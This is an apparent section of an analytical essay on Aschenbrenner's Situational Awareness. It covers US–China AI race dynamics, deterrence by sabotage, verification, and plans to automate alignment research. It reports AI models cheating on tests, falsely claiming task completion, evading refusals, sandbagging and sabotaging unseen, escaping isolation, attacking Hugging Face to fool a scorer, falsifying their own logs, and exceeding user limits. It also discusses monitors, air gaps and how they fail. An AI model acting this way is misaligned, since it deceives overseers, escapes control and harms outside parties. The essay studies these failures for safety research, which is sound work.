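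The disagreement is partly about how fast takeoff would be. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a lead of only months over China can become a large gap in capability once AI does the research. If progress runs ten times faster than today, a three-month lead is worth two and a half years of today's progress. If takeoff instead lasts several years, which fits the present evidence better, the gap grows more slowly and the follower has time to copy, steal or catch up, so a decisive advantage requires a longer lead.

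Defeating an army is also easier than getting people to do what one wants. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to install or keep the governments it wanted. Aschenbrenner also cites Iraq, but for the earlier collapse of its army in 100 hours. Mateusz's more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently repelled every attempt at contact. These cases count against the assumption that military superiority would let the United States settle the world's political future without sacrificing more than it was willing to. They don't refute Aschenbrenner's military claim, since American forces could destroy anything on North Sentinel if they had a reason to.

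### What a rival would do about it

A government may fear a foreign project to find its submarines even if it is unsure they can be found. Katzke and Futerman, of Convergence Analysis and the University of Oxford, grant the advocates of racing two premises: superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and know this. They argue that anyone who accepts these premises should expect a race to be disastrous, because it could start a war, its speed would make loss of control more likely, and even a successful project would threaten democracy at home.

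The argument that a superintelligence project could lead to war starts from nuclear deterrence. In a 1990 joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union aimed to remove the temptation to strike first by giving priority to weapons that could survive an attack. Chinese strategists likewise value a balance in which each side remains vulnerable to the other. A project that might find and destroy the surviving weapons threatens this stability. China and Russia could then rationally regard it as a threat to their existence, and they would have to act before it was finished, because afterwards they could no longer threaten to retaliate.

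Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might risk attacking the United States because it expects the conflict to stay limited, since Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. The rival could use cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. It would only need to destroy enough to remove the American lead. A shorter version of the paper, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), describes the choice facing Chinese planners as permanent subordination or military action.

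A rival could also steal the model. If its spies can get in, the rival keeps pace and the lead disappears, but if they can't, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out of this dilemma and reject each. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and there would be no need to beat it. The project might stay secret, but its power consumption, buildings and staff would be hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expects to win, but then the race would have to be so close that nobody could slow down for safety without falling behind. Strict security would also make a national project easier to attack, because it gathers the work in a few guarded places.

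The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because security can delay theft without ruling it out, and a rival that expects to steal the model eventually has a reason to wait. Theft also has more historical precedent than attack. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union responded with spies and its own bomb programme. American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear programme are a precedent for force, but in that case stronger states attacked a weaker one, whereas China would be attacking a nuclear power with a larger arsenal than its own.

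In a footnote to Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner acknowledges a strong incentive to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before the enemy can build missile defences or drone swarms. He proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits. But by then China would be most afraid and have the least time left to act, and it would have to trust a promise that nobody could later enforce. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia, for one, would take comfort in American assurances of peaceful use.

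### Forty-three games

Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the race to advanced AI, provides some evidence of how people behave in this position. Small teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Tencent. They spend research capacity to move up a tree of technologies that ends in AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

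In "quite a few" of the games, the trailing bloc attacked to stop the front-runner. In a few, players used nuclear weapons. In around a third of the most recent games, the contest for chips led China to invade Taiwan and seize its semiconductor plants. Often more than one team reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, so there was no single winner. No team delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

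One finding suggests that the race-to-lead strategy could fail even if its alignment plan works. The facilitators frequently saw strong safety efforts come to nothing because a state that was behind started a war to keep its rival from locking in its values. The other side feared an American system even if it was aligned. The facilitators came to regard an early agreement guaranteeing each side's autonomy as critical.

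These games are weak evidence about how real governments would act. The facilitators, who helped design the game and wrote the paper, acknowledge that they may have steered the stories. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. All but one of the games with a known location took place in Europe or the United States, so the people playing Chinese leaders were mostly Westerners interested in AI risk. Katzke and Futerman cite the exercise as regularly producing direct military conflict, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no count of the attacks, and their example of one is a joint cyber operation. Players also didn't face the consequences of a war, as real leaders would. The results are most useful for showing that well-informed people, given these incentives, readily think of attacking.

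### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang oppose a Manhattan Project for AI. They predict that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for dominance, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin with spying and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and use missiles against data centres only as a last resort. They see this threat as a source of stability, because if every government expects such attacks, none has much reason to start the project.

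They most want to deter fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier projects are currently easy to disrupt because the data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money away from research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, whereas in a race each side slows its rival to get ahead.

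Wildeford and Delaney object that AI lacks the features that make nuclear deterrence work. Everyone recognises a nuclear launch, but AI research becomes automated in small steps, none of which looks like a reason for war. In Aschenbrenner's own slower scenario, AI already does more than 90 per cent of the work a year before full automation. A rival that waited for the last 10 per cent might strike too late, while one that struck earlier would be starting a conflict over something companies do every day. The rival would also have to know how far the work had got, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder to find out than the proposal assumes.

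Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, so it needs weapons that survive and a known attacker. Sabotage stops the project before it produces anything, and it works even if nobody finds out who did it. They also think vague warnings can work, since the United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has yet taken down its power grid. Another objection is that automated research might reach superintelligence in days or weeks. They reply that most projections give it months to years, which is long enough to intervene.

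Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a harder objection. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or carries on and suffers sabotage, so it might as well carry on. This holds only if the sabotage does no harm beyond the loss of the project, as might be true of covert sabotage. A missile strike would do far more harm, and the prospect of one should frighten a government. But China might not dare to launch one, since the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response even to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A threat of attack is therefore either too mild to deter much or too severe to be easily believed.

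Hendrycks and Khoja argue that mild sabotage has some value even when it fails to deter a project, because it can delay the work and guarding against it leaves fewer resources for research. They also hope that the pressure will push governments towards talks and inspections. But if projects became well protected against spies and hackers, rivals could sabotage them only with missiles, and *Against racing to AGI* warns that this would be dangerously unstable. Aschenbrenner considers better security urgent, but it would have this side effect.

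### How much trust restraint requires

Advocates of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will race.

They illustrate this with numbers. If both sides hold back, each gets 10. A state that races alone gets 2, because it still risks war, loss of control and upheaval at home. If both race, each gets 1, and a state that holds back while the other races gets 0. (Their printed payoff table gives this game only if the second number in each cell belongs to the player choosing the row. On the usual reading, with the row player's number first, a state does better by holding back whatever the other does, and there is no dilemma.)

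Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. Restraint is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is the better choice if 10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9. A government that thought its rival had a 12 per cent chance of holding back should therefore hold back too.

This very low threshold depends on the 2. If racing alone is worth W, restraint pays when p exceeds 1/(11 − W):

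| Value of racing alone (W) | Chance of the other side's restraint above which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/9 |
| 6 | 1/5 |
| 9 | 1/2 |
| 9.5 | 2/3 |
| 10 | no chance short of certainty is enough |
| more than 10 | restraint never pays |

In the last row, the trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold rises slowly at first and then steeply, so a modest difference in how much two governments value winning could lead them to opposite conclusions about whether a treaty is worth signing.

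Confidence in alignment raises W, the payoff from winning the race. A government that expects to lose control of superintelligence has little to gain from building it first. One that thinks alignment is tractable sees much less danger in winning, and if it also expects to avoid war and keep its democracy intact, W could come close to 10 or pass it. Mutual racing would probably be worth more too, since either winner would be more likely to keep control. If W is 9 and mutual racing is worth 3 instead of 1, restraint makes sense only if the probability that the rival also holds back is at least 3/4, rather than 1/2.

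Another example in the paper uses probabilities instead of points. The United States believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling the superintelligence it is about to build. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers equally disastrous whether or not China can control it. Building carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster and stopping a 20 per cent risk, so the United States builds. Inspections that cut the Chinese risk to 5 per cent would reverse the decision. But if American engineers became 99 per cent confident of control, the inspections would have to bring the Chinese risk below 1 per cent. Progress on alignment, or even just optimism about it, therefore makes it harder to arrange restraint.

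China makes the same calculation. If Beijing hears American officials and executives say that alignment is manageable and victory would be permanent, it should think Washington less likely to hold back. Katzke and Futerman point to Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991", which describes a world where the democracies keep the dominance they had when the Soviet Union fell. A Chinese strategist would have good reason to take that as a warning.

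### Breakout and verification

Aschenbrenner objects to a treaty mainly because a country could too easily break it with a crash programme and win before the others responded. In a footnote to Situational Awareness, he contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each superpower with so many thousands of warheads that secretly building some more would have gained neither side much. He thinks an agreement not to build superintelligence would be like one to give up all nuclear weapons, under which the first country to rebuild a few could threaten everyone else. He also cites the naval limits agreed after the First World War as an example of disarmament that failed to produce stability while technology was changing quickly.

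Whether he is right depends largely on how quickly rivals would notice. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance tend to expose other military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that agreements work best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology isn't integrated into the wider economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. Satellites could detect the buildings, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips could provide the remaining information.

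They add that verification need not be perfect. With their payoffs, inspections would only have to convince each side that the chance of the other complying was slightly above one in nine. AI Frontiers argues that the worse the consequences of a race, the more uncertainty states can tolerate in an agreement to avoid one. This is correct for the game as they set it up, but a government that put W at 9 would need much better inspections.

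The sudden jump would also be hard to detect, because it would run on existing chips and there might be no new building for a satellite to photograph. Inspectors would have to know what existing data centres were computing, and many of those would be doing ordinary commercial work. If algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, the same training run would need about 300 times less computing power after five years. Katzke and Futerman concede that smaller or widely distributed training runs would make control harder. Under a fast takeoff, inspectors would also have to detect cheating within weeks, before a few months' head start became decisive.

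The case for relying on verification is therefore strongest if takeoff is slow, because a party that cheats gains less and inspectors have longer to catch it. Under a fast takeoff, a treaty would probably have to restrict large stocks of chips or automated AI research well before superintelligence seemed near. Only a few games of Intelligence Rising produced an agreement to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly. When the facilitator then secretly asked the parties whether they would comply, usually at least one party with large research resources chose to cheat.

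### Whether China is racing

A trust dilemma makes it important to know what the other side intends. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended its crash programme as a way to win a race, but the journalist Garrison Lovely found that its report cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI for a decisive advantage. Mateusz looked for such evidence in early 2025 and found little. The Chinese Communist Party had not taken a clear public position on AGI. AI was one of its several major priorities, and it seemed mostly interested in particular applications. The party wanted China to lead in AI and gain economic and military strength from it, but many governments want that without seeking to dominate the world.

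Aschenbrenner's claim is harder to test because it concerns what China will do once it recognises the stakes. Situational Awareness predicts an all-out effort when the party "wakes up", but allows that Beijing might instead decide that AI threatens its rule and regulate it heavily. Evidence from early 2025 can't settle this, since AI has advanced a great deal since then and a secret programme would leave little trace in public documents. It does show that the case for racing relied on a forecast about China rather than an observed Chinese project. Mateusz warns that an American crash programme could make the forecast come true by giving China the reason to race that it had lacked.

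In April 2025 AI Frontiers called for talks between the US and Chinese governments, in which officials and technical experts would work out a shared view of the dangers and then methods of verification. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. An incident channel could help a government find out whether a failure at one of its data centres was an accident or an attack, which matters a good deal if both countries are preparing to sabotage each other. Neither government could use it to learn whether the other had handed its AI research over to machines.

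## How the plan would align superintelligence during the jump

Handing AI research over to machines is central to Aschenbrenner's plan for safety. The *Superalignment* chapter of *Situational Awareness* splits the alignment problem in two. People would align the first systems able to do AI research, and those systems would then work out how to align their far more capable successors while other copies of the same systems built them. Aschenbrenner calls this muddling through. He thinks a simple, once-and-for-all solution might exist, but he doesn't count on anyone finding it.

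### Why human ratings stop working

Developers in 2024 relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human ratings and works only while the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Aschenbrenner imagines a superhuman system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has just invented. A rater could only guess whether the code contained a hidden back door, and training on those guesses would reward code with a well-hidden back door as readily as code without one. The growing difficulty of rating had already raised raters' pay from a few dollars for simple work to about $100 an hour for hard science questions.

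The ratings matter because misbehaviour often helps a model achieve its goal. A capable model trained by trial and error to run a business at a profit can make money through lying, fraud and hacking, and training will reinforce these unless somebody notices and penalises them. Aschenbrenner therefore thinks of alignment mostly as adding side constraints, such as not lying and not breaking the law. He accepts that a system might turn out benign without them, but he doesn't want to rely on that when the system may be running an army.

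### Bets on the first superhuman systems

The first systems able to automate AI research would already be superhuman at the easier parts, such as coding and mathematics. Aschenbrenner compares supervising them to a bright high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate, and supervising true superintelligence to a first grader doing the same. His research bets are meant for supervising the first systems, not true superintelligence.

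Judging work is usually easier than doing it. A paper may take months to write, but a reader can judge its quality in a couple of hours, though fraud may take longer to find. Expert raters should therefore catch a lot of misbehaviour by a system somewhat smarter than they are. This has limits, since GPT-3 could not reliably have caught GPT-4 misbehaving. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites results on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. People still catch many such errors fairly easily, but models seem to make them more often on harder tasks, which also tend to be harder to check.

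AI assistants could help raters check work they could not check alone, an approach called scalable oversight. A person who would never find a bug in a million lines of code can quickly confirm it if a second model points to line 394,894. In a related method, debate, two models argue opposite sides and a person judges. Aschenbrenner expects such methods to help when there is too much work to check. He is less hopeful about ideas beyond the supervisor's understanding, as when someone who knows only Newton's physics has to judge quantum mechanics. Bowkis and colleagues find problems even with ideas the supervisor can understand. Most of these methods divide a hard question into easier ones, but some of the easier ones, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one, still need judgement. The existing methods also have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend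 on one another.

He favours generalisation, though he admits to some bias because he worked on it. If people train a model to be honest on questions they can check, it may also be honest on questions they can't. Models that learned good behaviour from ratings in English tend to behave well in French too. His own 2023 experiment, in which a small model supervised a larger one, was an early test of this idea. Better evidence now comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares the company's flagship model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote some of the tests only after it had finished training Astra. In one, an automated reviewer refused to let the model take an action. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs and Astra in none. In another, the model met a warning or a block during ordinary office work. Sol looked for a way round it in 64 per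 cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent.

Those are large improvements in situations the model had not trained on. But OpenAI could still tell whether the model had misbehaved, so the tests don't show whether good behaviour would also carry over to situations that nobody can check, which the plan depends on.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, might help with alignment. Aschenbrenner thinks fully reverse-engineering a large model is a long shot, comparable to reverse-engineering the human brain, but he has more faith in targeted methods. For instance, researchers have found where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and edited it so that the model places the tower in Rome. A similar method might produce a lie detector. But he warns in a footnote that several internal signals may look like the one for truth. One might track what the model knows,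 and another what its human raters would believe. The two would agree on questions that people can answer correctly.

The simplest approach by far is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Aschenbrenner called this "criminally underrated". He expected it to help with the first AGIs but no longer be available by the end of takeoff, because English is surely not the most efficient way for a machine to think.

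Some of that loss has come early. In September 2026, Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* described a technique called recurrent depth, in which a model runs its work through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing any text. Part of Astra's reasoning therefore never appears in words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, objected that the original press report had caused undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of the technique. A year earlier he had co-written a paper that called monitoring chains of thought valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

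OpenAI's own tests give some grounds for the alarm. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is less likely to put anything incriminating there. Forkast reports control scores of 16.1 per cent for Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and it stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it asked the model to hide.

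The loss of readable reasoning also makes other evidence harder to interpret. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' chains of thought. If Astra reveals less there, some of its misbehaviour may have gone undetected.

Aschenbrenner had suggested a red line requiring that a model's reasoning always remain readable and faithful to what the model is doing. OpenAI released Astra after finding that it was harder to monitor, and added automated monitoring wherever the model uses tools. Companies may therefore find such a red line hard to keep to even in commercial competition, and a race between two governments would make it harder.

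His last bet is adversarial testing, which means finding every kind of failure in the laboratory before it happens outside. Researchers can, for example, plant a hidden fault in a model and see whether safety training removes it. In early work, some planted faults survived. In a similar, more recent test, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking exercises with a forbidden shortcut available. Without its usual safeguards, Sol made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra made none.

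The AI Security Institute got the opposite ranking. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of the Institute's simulation runs, and Sol in 6.3 per cent. Astra sometimes continued after reasoning that the action was out of bounds. The Institute cautioned that OpenAI's standard safeguards were off and that the model may have suspected it was in a simulation. Astra is also the better hacker, so it would complete more attacks even if it were no more inclined to start them. Still, a developer who ran only one of these tests would have wrongly predicted the ranking in the other. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the science of measuring alignment was in its infancy, and his plan needs it to be mature by the time takeoff starts.

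### Trusting researchers that nobody has aligned yet

Once people trust the first superhuman systems, Aschenbrenner would set millions of copies to work on alignment and give them a large share of the available computing power. He would want extremely high confidence in the methods before each further OOM, and the takeoff he describes covers five. If the risks were independent, a team that was 95 per cent sure at each step would have a 77 per cent chance of getting through all five. A team that was 99 per cent sure at each step would still have a 5 per cent chance of failing. The risks are probably not independent, because a system misaligned at the second step would be doing the alignment research for the third.

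He raises the obvious objection himself, asking why developers who aren't sure that a system is aligned should believe what it tells them about alignment.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks there is a real chance of getting past this. He wants to build an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would qualify, and he expects it to be much easier. If people could eventually align superintelligence by themselves, they could also do it with such an AI's help, and probably sooner. It would be odd to insist that humans align superintelligence without AI help when hardly anyone expects them to build it that way.

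The most frightening way for the plan to fail is scheming, where an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers would reject. A schemer could sabotage the research or deliberately do it badly. Carlsmith sees three ways around the problem. First, the earliest systems good enough to do the research may not be schemers. He finds this plausible if they are built much like the models of 2025, which he thought were quite unlikely to be scheming. Second, researchers may learn to detect and prevent scheming. Third, they could use a schemer, with safeguards, for work they can check very thoroughly. He says this last option should scare us, and he would accept it only as a temporary measure.

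A July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents fits none of these cases neatly. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned about it in six days on OpenAI's premises. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

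The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but more than 90 per cent of those active on the message board at the time joined in anyway, because they thought it would help the others. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

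An automated alignment researcher would be in a similar position. It would have a very hard, possibly impossible problem, a system scoring its answers, and many colleagues with much the same training. Wanting a good score was enough to make the agents in July corrupt the evidence, and they needed no long-term plan against humanity. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that the incident feels to her more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, though there is no agreed scale for such a judgement. She worries more specifically that another jump of this size could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company and recruit later, more capable models into it.

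The incident also contains some good news for the plan. The agents wrote down their intentions, often very explicitly, and outsiders could reconstruct what had happened. The agents were trying to fool a scorer and made little effort to fool people. OpenAI designed its test with the forbidden shortcut after the incident, and Astra's clean result there suggests that training against cheating on other tasks helps somewhat. It is harder to say whether that training addresses the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and whether a developer's countermeasures would reliably address it.

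### Checking the work

Alignment research could also go wrong without any bad intent. Bowkis and colleagues worry that honest AI researchers could produce a convincing but wrong case that the next system is safe. They set aside scheming and situations where researchers know they have failed to find a solution.

Nobody can measure directly whether a powerful system would misbehave in the world, since finding out could be catastrophic. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how informative these are. Human researchers make mistakes about this too, but the mistakes of an AI doing this work may be harder to spot, because training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. An AI may also make errors that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so tipping off the model it was testing.

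Developers could also underestimate the risk by treating related pieces of evidence as independent. Suppose that they initially give a new system a 50 per cent chance of being a schemer, and that automated researchers then produce ten papers, each of which halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI systems work, that this assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and that the papers provide no evidence if it is. The risk is then about 5 per cent, or fifty times higher, even if each paper's reasoning is sound given the assumption.

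Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks much of the work is easier to check than this. Sometimes researchers only need to raise a number, such as a model's honesty score. A lot of alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging. He is most worried about conceptual research, which researchers can check only by thinking and arguing, because no experiment would settle the matter. Overall strategies and safety cases fall partly into this group. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using a huge amount of it to test methods for checking the rest. He also points out that companies need to solve many of the same problems to automate medicine, business strategy and AI research, so they have strong commercial reasons to try.

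The easiest part of this programme now seems to work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to correct ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five copies worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. A copy would read the literature, propose a method and train the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on several public tests and rejected the method if the model had become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

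The best methods reduced all ten faults but did not fully fix them. The gains carried over to a test the AI researchers had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. In two side experiments on flattery, the full set-up closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, and gave each up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven faults that people attempted, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the AI, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the AI cost about $4 an hour and the people $150, which matters a great deal for a problem that can be solved by making many cheap attempts. Starting the AI with a human idea made no difference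 to its performance.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these were resubmissions of the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight cases the AI tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result. The copies also proposed similar methods: 98 per cent of those on flattery used the same basic approach, as did 95 per cent of those on power-seeking. This similarity is harmless when an outside test decides what works, but it would be a serious weakness if people had to rely on the copies' combined judgement, as Bowkis and colleagues fear.

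Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had good tests. They make no claim about research that is hard to check, and they note that a researcher more intent on scoring well could evade their monitor. The experiment supports Carlsmith's belief that AI can automate the checkable work, but it does not show whether doing a large amount of it would make the rest checkable too, as he hopes.

### Keeping pace with capabilities

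Alignment research might succeed too late. Aschenbrenner worries that it will be harder to automate than capabilities research because it has fewer clear measures of success, and that leaders in a race will give the computing power to capabilities. Chen and colleagues add that slow experiments could also delay it. Their copies could try hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour to train and the tests were quick. But some dangerous faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment on them would also take days. They expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capabilities.

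OpenAI's next model showed that capability can improve while alignment gets worse. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits its users set. It carried on without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and was less reliable in reporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between wanting a model to push through obstacles and wanting it to respect the ones that are there for a reason.

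The regression came within weeks of a model that OpenAI had called a significant step forward in alignment. The company has kept the underlying base model and plans to find the cause and train the problem away. It may well succeed, since an unwanted trade-off in one training run is far from proof that alignment is hard. The decision also counts against Aschenbrenner's 2024 complaint that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety. But OpenAI had time to investigate because nothing forced it to launch in October. During a takeoff, the same regression would appear while automated researchers were already building the next model.

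OpenAI wrote in a report, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Carlsmith draws a similar conclusion about the handover. Successful automation would ease the pressure to hold capabilities back, but he thinks that frantically doing a lot of alignment research in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous, and that extra time would still be very valuable.

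### Defences in case alignment fails

Aschenbrenner expects some failures and wants several layers of protection to keep them from becoming catastrophes. He would keep the systems in a data centre with no connection to the outside world and require several people to approve sensitive actions. Weaker but trusted models would monitor the stronger ones, perhaps using as much computing power as the stronger models. Developers would remove most knowledge of biology and chemistry from training so that a rogue system could not easily design a weapon. They would also delay the riskiest kinds of training for as long as possible, especially rewarding a model only for the final outcome of a long task, which could teach it to pursue long-term goals of its own.

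Situational Awareness acknowledges that a true superintelligence could probably get around almost any of these layers, so they would mainly protect people during early takeoff. Aschenbrenner also expects military pressure to weaken them before long. He suggests having the superintelligence design weapons in isolation and sending only the simpler weapons into the field.

Recent incidents show that even the basic layers still need much work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI tightened its controls, but on 20 September 2026 an agent that was meant to be offline during training found a gap and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. (The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.)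 The monitoring worked, and the delay was tolerable for a system with today's abilities. But an automated researcher working at 100 times human speed, which Aschenbrenner thinks possible, could do ten days of round-the-clock human work in two and a half hours.

These failures are not evidence that isolation is impossible. An air gap is an old and well-understood precaution, and Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that the labs were not on track to build one. But agents are more useful when they can download software, use the internet and work with other agents, and each of these abilities gives them a possible way out.

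### From current models to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner writes that he is "incredibly bullish" on the technical tractability of the problem. He sees easy progress to be made across the field, and he thinks deep learning has turned out better than people feared ten years earlier, in that models often just do what their trainers meant. Yet he also calls muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan", and he ends the chapter by saying that "we're counting way too much on luck here". He is optimistic about what careful researchers could achieve with enough time, but he fears that the people in charge will be rushed and careless.

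The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports both attitudes, at least for the early systems. Some kinds of misbehaviour became much rarer from one model to the next, and AI systems can already find useful fixes for faults that people know how to measure. But models' reasoning is starting to become harder to read, different tests of the same model give conflicting results, and agents have escaped from isolation more than once. This evidence suggests that aligning somewhat-superhuman systems is feasible, but nobody has yet reliably aligned even today's models.

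Drawing conclusions about superintelligence is much harder, and failures are more informative than successes. If a training method doesn't stop agents from cheating while people can still read their reasoning and check the results, nobody should trust it with a system that is better at hiding it. A success may be temporary, since the model may be too weak to deceive its testers or may behave well because it suspects a test. Even a real success shows only that the method works where people can recognise good behaviour. Some failures may be temporary too, since rushed training can produce bad behaviour that more care would have prevented.

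The plan's best hope is to take small steps, with each system aligning one only slightly more capable than itself. Chen and colleagues tried a single step. They had Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 158. The early version had received some basic alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. In about 60 hours, using only 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised its score on an alignment audit of ten faults to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for Anthropic's full programme.

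Two points is a very small step. On the past trend that Cunningham and colleagues used, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so the five OOMs of Aschenbrenner's takeoff would add roughly 75. That is 37 steps of the size Chen and colleagues tried, or one every ten days for a year. Aschenbrenner expects only a handful of big training runs in that time. With five runs, each new system would be 15 points above the one aligning it, about the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers could test a step of that size now by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet the job that Sonnet 5 had and seeing how close it came to 72 per cent.

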